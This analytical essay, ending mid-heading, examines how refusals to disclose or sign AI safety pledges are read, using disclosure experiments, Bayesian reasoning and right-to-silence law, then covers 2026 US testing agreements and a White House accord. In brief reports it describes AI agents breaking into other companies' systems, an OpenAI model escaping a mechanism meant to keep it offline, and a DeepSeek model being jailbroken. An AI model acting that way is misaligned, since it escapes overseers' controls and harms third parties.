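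Studios also opened more films cold over time, from about 6 per cent in 2000–2005 to about 18 per cent in 2006–2009, among films with known budgets. The premium was indistinguishable from zero in the first period and large in the second. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning how little filmgoers read into a missing review. A voluntary practice that depends on fear of suspicion could weaken in the same way if a few companies stop taking part and nothing happens to them.

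### When refusing is worse than a bad answer

Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School found a much harsher reaction to silence in experiments published in 2016. Business Insider's *There's a simple but counterintuitive way to get everyone from potential employers* describes one in which participants chose between two possible dates after reading their answers about five kinds of unsavoury behaviour. One had answered every question and admitted to frequent bad behaviour, while the other had answered three and declined to answer two. Although the second person could at worst be as bad as the first, 79 per cent of participants preferred the first.

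Another experiment involved two job applicants and a form that asked for their worst ever exam grade. One applicant wrote "F" and the other declined to answer. According to Discover, 89 per cent of participants would rather hire the applicant who wrote "F".

In Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), John rejects the explanation that participants imagined something terrible behind the refusal. When asked to estimate each applicant's worst grade from 0 to 100, participants gave a significantly higher grade to the applicant who had declined to answer than to the one who had disclosed an F, yet they found the applicant who declined less trustworthy. The higher estimate isn't surprising, since an F is the lowest grade, but it means that participants were punishing the refusal itself and not a grade they believed to be worse.

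This distrust also affected what people did with real money. John and colleagues gave one player $5, and the player could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the partner could return some of it. Players sent less to partners who hadn't answered personal questions than to those who had, and so got less back. The experimenters had decided at random which partners would withhold answers, so players were penalizing partners for something unrelated to their honesty.

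The number game may show a trace of the same reaction. Jin and colleagues asked 26 of the NYU participants to guess again at a number that a sender had withheld, this time with no effect on the sender's earnings. Their average guess rose by 0.21. Some may have guessed low earlier to punish the sender, although the sample was small and the rise could have been chance. If they were punishing the sender, their earlier guesses made them look more sceptical about the hidden number than they were.

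### Whether the audience notices and finds out

The two findings are compatible, partly because the experiments measured different judgements. Receivers in the number game estimated a number, while participants in the hiring experiment decided whom to trust. Someone can believe that a hidden grade is probably better than an F and still not want to hire the person hiding it. Similarly, people could overrate an AI company's undisclosed safety results and still distrust its managers for withholding them.

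The audience also has to notice the silence. John told the Harvard Gazette that people look down on those who withhold information they expected to hear, for example after a direct question. An interviewer who never asks about drug use won't notice that a candidate hasn't mentioned it, and in the short run the candidate does better to keep quiet. Shoppers can easily overlook a missing label, and filmgoers a missing review.

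Seeing others answer can create the same expectation as a direct question. If nearly all AI labs publish their results for a dangerous capability, a reader comparing them will notice that the last lab's are missing, whereas silence is unremarkable when only one lab has published. The side-by-side forms in the dating and hiring experiments made missing answers obvious. People can penalise silence without such a comparison, though, as players in the money game did when dealing with only one partner.

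People can notice silence and still misinterpret it. Receivers in the number game could see that the sender had reported nothing, but they still guessed too high until feedback corrected them. Feedback also doesn't help much if people don't connect it with the silence. Filmgoers quickly find out whether a film is bad, but many may never learn that the studio had kept it from critics, so they can be disappointed repeatedly without becoming suspicious of the next film withheld from critics.

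None of these studies involved an AI company, so they can only suggest how people would judge one. A journalist can come close to recreating the hiring experiment by sending several companies the same question and printing their replies together. Readers would see which company had declined to answer, and might well trust it less than a rival that admitted to a weakness, even if they didn't think its models were more dangerous. The journalist may never learn what the company withheld, so has little chance to find out whether the suspicion was fair.

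A regulator that tests models can compare what a company published about earlier models with what its own testers found, and gradually learn what the company's omissions usually mean. This resembles the version of the number game with feedback, but there are far fewer major AI models than rounds in the game, and the tests change from model to model. A regulator without access to the models gets no such feedback, so it may know exactly what a company could have disclosed and still be too generous about why it didn't.

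Ordinary users have the least reason to react. Many choose a model for its price or usefulness and may never look for a system card. They also can't learn from using the model whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Jin and colleagues similarly note that people can't easily tell from eating a salad dressing that its nutritional value is poor.

Users may also prefer not to be suspicious of a product they rely on. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet had participants interpret messages from senders who could withhold information. Some messages were about a neutral subject and others were about something that affected how participants saw themselves. Participants were less sceptical when scepticism would have led to an unwelcome conclusion about themselves. Relying on an AI model gives users a different kind of stake, but it could have a similar effect.

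A company will feel pressure to disclose only if it expects people to react badly to its silence, and such expectations can be wrong. Senders in the number game predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average. Film studios appear to have been too cautious, since they withheld few films even though filmgoers rarely seemed to mind. Job applicants made the opposite mistake. According to Discover, 70 per cent of people in the applicant's role preferred not to answer a question about drug use, while those in the employer's role preferred a candidate who admitted to it. John suspects people underestimate how much refusing hurts them because they can see someone's shock at a bad answer but not the trust they lose by not answering. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judges the harm from its silence by its sales, because its customers may hardly notice a refusal that makes journalists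 and regulators distrust it.

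## How much a signature or a refusal tells an outsider

A safety pledge concerns future conduct, whereas an exam grade or a restaurant's hygiene score exists before anyone decides whether to reveal it. Signing is easy, and nobody can check the promise on the day the company makes it. A careless lab can't truthfully publish a good test score, but it can sign the same pledge as a careful lab. The unravelling argument therefore doesn't carry over to pledges, because it requires that bad companies can't imitate good ones. What outsiders can learn from a signature or a refusal depends on which kinds of company sign.

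### Ten labs and one pledge

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a lab is careful, given that it has signed. In words, it is the share of all labs that are careful and sign, divided by the share of all labs that sign. In symbols:

P(careful | signs) = P(signs | careful) × P(careful) / [P(signs | careful) × P(careful) + P(signs | careless) × P(careless)]

Here P(careful) is the outsider's estimate before anyone signs, and P(signs | careful) is the probability that a careful lab signs.

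Suppose there are ten labs, five careful and five careless, and outsiders can't tell which are which. If four careful labs and one careless lab sign, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a lab that signed is careful as 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 80 per cent. The table adds two other cases.

| Labs that sign | Chance that a signatory is careful | Chance that a holdout is careless |
|---|---|---|
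| 4 careful, 1 careless | 80% | 80% |
| 5 careful, 4 careless | 56% | 100% |
| 4 careful, 4 careless | 50% | 50% |

In the second case, pressure to join has persuaded nine of the ten labs to sign. Outsiders can be certain that the one holdout is careless, but they can't tell which of the signatories are the other four careless labs. They learn hardly anything from a signature, because the estimated chance of carelessness must still average 50 per cent across all ten labs. When nine labs sign, the estimate for each of them can't move far from 50.

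The certainty about the holdout is also easily lost. In the third case, one careful lab also refuses to sign. Careful and careless labs now sign at the same rate, which is called pooling, so outsiders learn nothing about a lab's care from whether it signed. The pledge still looks like a success because eight of the ten labs have signed.

Outsiders have to guess how often real careless and careful labs refuse. If the two kinds are equally common, and careless labs refuse 10 per cent of the time and careful labs 2 per cent, a lab that refuses is 83 per cent likely to be careless. If careful labs refuse 5 per cent of the time, the figure drops to 67 per cent. When only one or two companies have refused, there are too few cases to tell 2 per cent from 5.

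How much a refusal tells an outsider also depends on how common careless labs are. Suppose eight labs in ten are careful, and a careless lab is twice as likely to refuse as a careful one. A refusal then raises the probability that a lab is careless from 20 to 33 per cent. The refusal is evidence against the lab, but the lab is still probably careful.

### Why a careful company might stay out

A small company may opt out of a voluntary safety practice because of the cost, an excuse that a company with billions in revenue can't use. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, note that heavy regulation burdens start-ups and can leave a market to a few big companies. A demanding voluntary practice could have the same effect. If no start-up can afford to write a safety framework, neither careful nor careless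 start-ups will have one.

A company may also refuse because it disagrees with the terms. Meta, for instance, cited legal uncertainties and measures beyond the scope of the law when it refused to sign the EU Code of Practice, the voluntary code through which AI providers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Outsiders can learn more from such an objection if the company names the clause it rejects and publishes the promise it would make instead. Objecting that the terms are too strict is less reassuring than objecting that they are too vague, because a careless company has more reason to dislike strict terms.

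Fear of legal exposure could reverse the usual inference that a refusal signals guilt. A public promise lets regulators and customers hold a company to its word, and Han and colleagues list government action against deceptive business practices among the ways of enforcing voluntary standards. A company that expects enforcement will read the text closely and may decide not to sign, while one that expects nobody to check has less reason to hesitate.

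Once a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the model or monitor every use, so it can't honestly promise to do either. This is a good reason not to sign, but it won't reassure someone who thinks open release is itself dangerous. Still, outsiders already know which companies publish their weights, so they learn little from the refusal.

The Seoul commitments let signatories withhold sensitive commercial information, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason for refusing to sign them. It is a more convincing reason for refusing to give outside testers access to an unreleased model.

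Finally, a company that nobody invited hasn't refused anything. Organisers could settle this point by publishing the names of the companies they approached.

### The Chinese companies missing from Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 can help test these explanations, because many of the companies that didn't sign there later signed something similar. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments at the summit. According to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, so a lack of invitations doesn't explain why so few signed.

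In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. Like the Seoul signatories, they promised to attack their own models to test for severe threats, to be open about the models' abilities and limits, and to set up internal safety structures. Some of the wording was identical. A missing signature in Seoul that May therefore didn't mean that a company was unwilling to make safety promises.

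Differences between the two texts suggest why the companies might have stayed out. The Seoul commitments centre on each company's risk thresholds, or red lines. The Chinese text has more detailed requirements for protecting data and critical infrastructure, and a specific line on open-source models, which many Chinese developers release. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. He also argues that policy ideas last longer in China if they have visibly Chinese roots. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

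These explanations apply to careful and careless Chinese companies alike. Nearly all of them didn't sign the Seoul commitments, so an outsider couldn't use a missing signature to tell them apart. The missing signatures might still have been evidence about the group, if companies that avoid committing to red lines are more likely to take severe risks.

The December signatures are no easier to interpret. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the pledge, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work on it. The alliance's earlier recommendations and pledge, from 2019 and 2020, had become the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Whatever its attitude to safety, a company might therefore have signed to stay on good terms with the ministry or because it expected the promises to become law. Singer also mentions that users could easily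 bypass the safeguards of an earlier DeepSeek model, which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

### How a right to silence could help the innocent

Criminal courts have a similar problem with suspects who won't answer questions. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that an innocent suspect wants above all to explain himself, so only the guilty benefit from a right to silence. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, accept that innocent suspects rarely use the right but argue that the innocent benefit when guilty suspects use it.

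A guilty suspect can confess, lie or stay silent. Lying is risky because the police may have evidence he doesn't know about that disproves the lie, while nobody can disprove silence. If the jury isn't allowed to hold silence against him, he will often choose it. If the jury is allowed to, silence is almost as damaging as a confession, so he lies and tells the story an innocent person would tell. Jurors learn to discount such stories, and innocent suspects who can't corroborate theirs are more likely to go to prison.

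Seidmann and Stein compare an innocent suspect to the owner of a good used car. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, which is unfair to the owner of a good one. The owner can decide not to sell, but an innocent suspect can't withdraw from his trial. A right to silence helps him by giving guilty suspects a reason to stay silent instead of lying.

The appendix to their article gives a numerical example. A witness has met the suspect once, either during the crime or on one of three innocent occasions. If the suspect is guilty, the witness will confuse the crime with one of those occasions, but the suspect doesn't know which. The jury convicts if it thinks guilt is more than 90 per cent likely, and the other evidence makes guilt 75 per cent likely. Without a right to silence, a guilty suspect names an innocent occasion and hopes the witness's account will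 fit. He goes free 29 per cent of the time, and the jury convicts about 3 per cent of innocent suspects. With the right, a guilty suspect says nothing and goes free 58 per cent of the time, but the jury convicts no innocent suspects.

The right to silence helps the innocent here, but it frees far more guilty suspects. Of 100 such suspects, 75 are guilty, and the right lets about 22 more of them go free while saving fewer than one innocent person from conviction. A threshold of 90 per cent implies that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and by that standard the right does more harm than good in this example. Seidmann and Stein claim only that it may benefit society as a whole. They also find that it doesn't help innocent suspects when the evidence is weak, because the jury would acquit them anyway, and makes no difference when the evidence is so strong that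 guilty suspects do better to confess.

American and English law treat silence differently. In the United States, jurors may not infer guilt from a defendant's refusal to testify (*Griffin v. California*, 1965) or, generally, from a suspect's silence after the police have read him his rights (*Doyle v. Ohio*, 1976). American civil courts may draw an adverse inference from silence, but federal courts have held that it can't be the only basis for liability.

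The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 allowed criminal courts in England to infer guilt from a defendant's silence. Section 34, *Effect of accused's failure to mention facts when questioned or charged* (1995), applies when a defendant relies on a fact that he didn't mention to the police, although he "could reasonably have been expected to mention" it. In a 2007 case that New Law Journal's *Criminal evidence* (2007) summarises, Lord Justice Hughes told magistrates to ask whether the defendant has relied on such a fact, how he explains not mentioning it, and, if the explanation isn't reasonable, whether guilt is the proper inference. Under European human rights law, a conviction can't rest solely or mainly on silence.

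The English change provides some evidence for Seidmann and Stein's theory. Researchers compared police interviews at the same eight stations before and after the change. The share of suspects who refused to answer any questions fell from 10 to 6 per cent, and the share who refused some fell from 13 to 10 per cent, but the confession rate didn't change significantly. Suspects who would once have stayed silent were apparently denying guilt instead, as the theory predicts. But other changes in the same period might have contributed. Van Kessel, in *Quieting the Guilty and Acquitting the Innocent*, warns against applying English results to the United States, where police procedure and lawyers' habits are very different.

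### Objections to the theory

*The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty* (Bibas 2003) raises the most practical objection, which is that 80 to 90 per cent of American suspects talk to the police even though they have the right not to. In one study of 173 suspects, 79 made statements that didn't incriminate them, and the police got none of the 79 to commit to a demonstrably false alibi. Lying is therefore much safer than the theory assumes. It can also end an investigation early, which matters more to most suspects than what a jury would think, since only about 6 per cent of felony defendants go to trial. If most guilty suspects lie anyway, jurors have little reason to trust a denial. Seidmann and Stein had attributed much of this talking to suspects underestimating the risk of lying. Stein later defended the theory against its critics, and Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right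 to Silence*, concluded that the best data rejected competing models but not his own.

Van Kessel argues that the theory would undermine itself if it worked. If only guilty suspects stayed silent, jurors would notice and become more suspicious of silence, whatever the judge told them. They would also become more willing to believe suspects who spoke, which would tempt the guilty to start lying again.

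Leshem (2009), in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, argues that innocent suspects may also prefer silence, because they might misremember something or be unable to prove a true story, and the evidence at trial might then seem to contradict them. If innocent and guilty suspects both stay silent, jurors have less reason to treat silence as a sign of guilt. This resembles the third case in the table, in which a careful lab and a careless one both refuse. Leshem agrees that the right to silence makes verdicts less accurate overall, because the jury has to ignore useful information.

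### Would free refusal keep AI pledges informative?

If companies could refuse a pledge without penalty, more careless labs might do so, and a signature would be better evidence that a lab is careful. In the second case in the table, five careful labs and four careless ones signed, so a signatory was 56 per cent likely to be careful. If three of the careless labs had refused, that figure would have been 83 per cent.

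But letting labs refuse without penalty makes a signature informative only if signing dishonestly is risky. A witness might expose a guilty suspect's lie, whereas a careless lab that signs a vague pledge with no audit or deadline runs almost no risk. It would probably sign even if no one held refusal against it, since it would still get some credit for signing. Bibas's objection is therefore even stronger for AI pledges than for police interviews.

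Companies would also have to believe that refusing would not be held against them. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial*, a 2005 working paper, models a trial and finds that the right affects how often defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it. Otherwise, guilty defendants prefer to claim innocence. A judge can instruct a jury to ignore silence, but nobody can instruct an AI company's customers, investors and critics to ignore a refusal. Van Kessel's argument implies that these people would become more suspicious of refusals if mostly careless labs refused.

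The moral case for protecting silence is also weaker for AI companies. Seidmann and Stein defend the right to silence in criminal trials because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. They accept adverse inferences in civil cases, where the two kinds of error matter about equally. A company that loses a contract through unfair suspicion suffers far less than someone wrongly sent to prison, while trusting a careless developer could put many people in danger. The American civil rule therefore seems to fit AI companies better than the criminal one. Applied to them, it would let a refusal add to other evidence of carelessness but not replace it.

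If a company says that its models are safe but won't sign a pledge or allow a test, outsiders could also use the English questions and ask whether it could reasonably have been expected to take part, and why it refused. They would infer carelessness only if the explanation was poor. They would infer it about a rich company that gives no reason, but not about a start-up that can't afford an outside evaluation.

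The American criminal rule doesn't stop the police from investigating a silent suspect more closely, and Seidmann and Stein expect them to do so. A government could similarly test a holdout's released models first, without assuming that they were dangerous, which would give a careful holdout a chance to dispel suspicion. But if signatories were exempt from these tests, careless labs would have a new reason to sign.

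### Punishing broken promises instead of refusals

Han and colleagues modelled a rule that leaves companies free to refuse a safety commitment but punishes those that make one and break it. In their model, two developers race to finish an AI system. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs money and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they finish together. A developer that works unsafely has a probability d of suffering a disaster and losing all its gains.

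The prize is so large that the other costs and earnings hardly affect the result. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize with probability 1 − d. As a pair, they do better than two safe developers if s(1 − d) is greater than 1, or if the risk d is less than 1 − 1/s. An unsafe developer can also beat a safe one to the whole prize, so individual developers are tempted to cut corners at higher levels of risk, up to 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is between these limits, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each is tempted to cut corners.

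Han and colleagues then let the developers agree to work safely before the race starts. The agreement holds only if both accept it. If a developer accepts and then works unsafely, its rival or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down, though a rival that does this also loses some speed. A developer that refuses the agreement is never punished. The model follows a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategies are doing well.

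When the risk of disaster is low, most developers refuse the commitment and work unsafely. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, most make the commitment, keep it and punish rivals that break it. At higher risks, the most common strategy is to refuse the commitment but work safely anyway, presumably because safety is then worthwhile even without an agreement. Refusals therefore come mostly from careless developers at low risk and from careful ones at high risk, so an outsider who didn't know the level of risk couldn't tell which kind had refused.

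As an alternative, Han and colleagues tested punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had promised anything. When punishment was effective and barely slowed the punisher, developers became too cautious at low risk. When it was less effective, many still worked unsafely at moderate risk. Voluntary commitments did better in both situations, but they also depended on effective punishment. If punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that signed and then broke their promise survived. Han and colleagues suggest damaging cheats' public reputations as one solution.

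Some of the model's assumptions favour this approach. It counts only the developers' gains and losses, so it treats corner-cutting as good for society even when the risk of disaster is 30 per cent, as long as the work goes fast enough. If a disaster also harmed the public, far less of this unsafe work would be acceptable. The model also assumes that someone notices when a developer breaks its promise. Refusal has a drawback too, because developers that are willing to commit will work unsafely if their rival refuses, so a company that refuses gives up the chance that its rival will work safely.

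The model contains no customers or journalists who punish refusal, but a simple calculation shows what they would add. Let g be the reputation that a careless lab gains by signing, r the penalty for refusing, q the probability that someone catches it breaking the pledge, and f the penalty if they do. The lab will sign, with no intention of keeping its word, if

g + r > q × f.

Suppose that g is 10, q is 20 per cent and refusal carries no penalty. A penalty of just over 50 for breaking the pledge is enough to keep the careless lab from signing. If public suspicion adds a penalty of 10 for refusing, the penalty for a breach has to rise above 100. If better monitoring let outsiders catch half of all breaches, just over 40 would be enough, even with the penalty for refusing.

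## How the US government has pressed companies to join

Customers and journalists can penalize a company for refusing by distrusting it, and a government can also restrict what the company sells. In 2026 the Trump administration asked AI developers to let CAISI test their models, to submit the most capable ones for review before release, and to sign a safety accord. None of this was compulsory. Officials pressed hardest over the testing agreements, while the companies that didn't sign the accord seem to have faced no consequences.

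### The testing agreements of May

A year earlier, a company could have refused testing at little risk. The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling the AI safety efforts it inherited from President Biden, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On his first day in office, Trump revoked an executive order (a president's instruction to federal agencies) in which Biden had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models.

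Attitudes changed in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*. That spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order for vetting models before release. An early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the vetting mandatory. In May, according to the Miami Herald, Politico reported that companies might need a government "green light" to release advanced models.

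On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre would test models before and after release, and had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that it could examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and some testing could happen in classified settings.

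Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, publicly explained the company's decision to agree by calling rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Sources at leading labs gave Axios more practical reasons. They wanted to get cyber defence tools to defenders faster, and they felt they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

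The threat of compulsory vetting puts more pressure on the last holdout than on a company that refuses alongside many others. If the government imposes vetting, every developer has to comply, including those that cooperated. A company therefore benefits from its rivals' cooperation whether or not it cooperates itself, and while many companies are refusing, one company's refusal would hardly change what the government does. But officials could cite the last holdout as proof that voluntary testing had failed, and its rivals would have reason to resent it, since they had joined partly to avoid compulsory vetting.

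### The order of 2 June

Trump dropped the idea of a mandatory "green light". In late May he abruptly withdrew an earlier version of his AI executive order after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a note by lawyers at Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the government review period from 90 days to 30. Politico called this the industry's "latest victory" in avoiding heavier oversight, as reported in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

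Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials decide this using a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer may submit it for up to 30 days of review before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

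This review is separate from CAISI's testing. The order gave CAISI no role, and the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. A company could join one arrangement and stay out of the other, although news reports often treated the two as one system.

Cooper and colleagues warned that developers who declined the review could face criticism if a model they released later harmed national security. This is adverse inference after the fact. Even if nobody suspects the company when it refuses, people will ask after an accident why it didn't let the government examine the model.

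Blaming companies more for an accident if they had refused review could encourage careless companies to join while careful ones stay out. Suppose a careful lab thinks its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, a careless lab knows that its own has a 10 per cent chance, and having refused review would add 50 units of blame after an accident. The expected extra blame from refusing is then 0.5 units for the careful lab and 5 for the careless one. If the delay and staff time needed for review are a burden of 2 units for each lab, only the careless lab gains by joining, and refusal becomes a sign of care. This assumes that review doesn't uncover the problem. If the careless lab expects officials to find the danger and act on it, it has a reason to refuse, and refusal becomes a sign of guilt again. Outsiders would have to know how thorough the review is to tell which effect is stronger.

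### Anthropic's models and Meta's missing agreement

Soon after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could act against a model without a licensing system. Citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, which the South Korean newspaper Herald Business names as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found this so impractical to enforce that it switched both models off worldwide. Anthropic made them available again after working with the government to strengthen their security.

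On 23 June, soon after that episode, the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review. According to Singh's summary of the story for Reuters, officials made the request in confidential emails, and four people familiar with it described it to the newspaper. Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models. The company told Reuters that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon.

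Commerce Department spokesman Ben Kass said CAISI regularly talks to companies about such agreements and called the approach "standard practice". No report described an explicit threat, and The Next Web called the situation "one of pressure rather than penalty". But given what had just happened to Anthropic, it saw the request more as the milder end of a range of measures than as a courtesy. The order doesn't require companies to let the government examine new models before release, but Herald Business reported that they had to. The mistake suggests how compulsory the arrangement looked to outsiders.

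It is unclear whether Meta signed. Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026. In August, Meta attended a White House meeting on the separate review framework, and it signed the September accord, but neither would give CAISI access to its models.

Meta never publicly explained the delay. The Next Web suggested that a company spending so heavily on AI would want to keep its newest designs secret, and mentioned an earlier breach that had put Meta's training secrets at risk. That is a reasonable argument, but Google, OpenAI and the others had agreed despite having secrets of their own. Outsiders also had a new reason to ask, because Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April, was closed, whereas anyone could download and test its earlier Llama models.

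Later events don't support the idea that the holdout was the dangerous company. In August, Meta revealed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had agreements with CAISI, had already disclosed breaches of the same kind. A few self-reported incidents can't establish that all three companies were equally careful, but they do show that companies with CAISI agreements could still have this kind of failure.

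### When the body that asks can also restrict

When rivals or campaigners ask a company to join a voluntary practice, they can hurt it mainly if other people notice its refusal and hold it against the company. A government with power over the company's products can penalize a refusal even if nobody else knows about it. The emails to Meta were confidential, so the public couldn't have punished Meta for its answer until the newspaper story appeared, but officials could have taken it into account.

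Even a small threat can be enough to make a company join. Suppose that taking a leading model off the market would cost its developer roughly $300 million, and that a testing agreement would cost it roughly $3 million in staff time and delay. The developer should join if it believes that refusing raises the risk of losing the model from the market by more than one percentage point. It could believe this without thinking that officials are vindictive, because they might be more cautious about a model they haven't been able to examine.

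Careful and careless developers stand to lose the same $300 million, so both join. Because of this pooling, outsiders learn little from a company's decision to join. Government testing may still be useful, because testers can find things that a signature doesn't reveal. But the public would need to see the results, or at least what the company changed because of them.

A serious objection to reading the Anthropic episode as a warning to holdouts is that Anthropic wasn't one. It had been giving the government access to unreleased models before officials restricted the two it had launched. If an agreement doesn't lower the risk of restriction, the $300 million gives a developer no reason to sign. It might even be a reason to refuse, because testing could supply the evidence for a restriction.

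Two models released later that summer seem to have avoided the fate of Anthropic's. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. These two cases can't prove that cooperation helped, since officials might have had no objection to the models anyway. But they were among the few examples available to a company deciding how to answer CAISI's email, and they made cooperation look safer than refusal.

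### A framework that outsiders can't read

The June order gave officials 60 days to work out how the voluntary review would operate. On 4 August, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to go through the draft. The White House told the participating companies the details but had no plans to tell the public. The White House finalised the framework in August, and CBS News reported on 10 September that the document still hadn't been released.

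Chris McGuire, who studies emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". According to Forlini, it was unclear whether the White House had national security reasons or just didn't want outside researchers to comment. Keeping the benchmark itself secret is easy to defend, because developers who knew exactly which tests decide whether a model is covered could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is much harder to see why the public can't know how long a review lasts, what officials may do with the results or which companies have agreed to take part.

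Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders often can't tell whether a company has opted out. Suppose that developers release ten new models and announce that the government reviewed five of them. Of the other five, four fell short of the benchmark, so their developers had nothing to submit, and one developer refused. Someone who knew the benchmark could identify the refusal, but outsiders can only give each of the five developers a 20 per cent chance of being the one that refused. A company with something to hide therefore gets the same benefit of the doubt as companies that had nothing to submit, as also happens with labs that may or may not have a test result.

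A careful company that refuses is also worse off if it can't discuss the terms, because it can say only that it had good reasons, and a careless company would say the same.

Officials know the benchmark, the terms and which companies have accepted them, so they can draw an adverse inference about a company that hasn't. The public can't do this, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials do it fairly. This may be enough to make developers answer to the government, but it won't let customers and researchers put pressure on holdouts.

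### The accord of 29 September

The White House published the accord in full, and at one page it is short. By then the administration faced growing pressure over AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Trump met technology executives for lunch and afterwards took questions on the White House driveway with the executives standing behind him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report. The accord sets out four commitments:

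- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so that models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls are working as intended.
- An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the auditors and the internal team.

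The chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House AI safety accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already put several of its practices in place. She adds that existing controls don't always work. An OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

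The accord contains no penalties. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations". Trump expected the companies to enforce it themselves, and told reporters that they would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He is partly right, because an accident at one lab could lead to regulation of all of them, which gives each an interest in the others' conduct. But the accord gives no company the right to inspect a rival, and the auditors report to the boards of the companies they audit.

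Some of the pressure to sign came from within the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner the week before. According to Stan's account of the reporting, Zuckerberg was sitting next to Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang helped gather support among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

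Three months after newspapers singled it out as the last holdout, Meta was leading an effort to get others to sign the accord. It may not have changed its mind about testing, because a company hires its own auditor under the accord, whereas a CAISI agreement lets the government examine its models. A company that helps write a pledge can also choose promises it finds easy to keep and still get credit for signing. The reports don't establish Zuckerberg's motive, and he might equally have wanted a simple text that rivals with very different views could accept.

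The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

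### Two missing signatures

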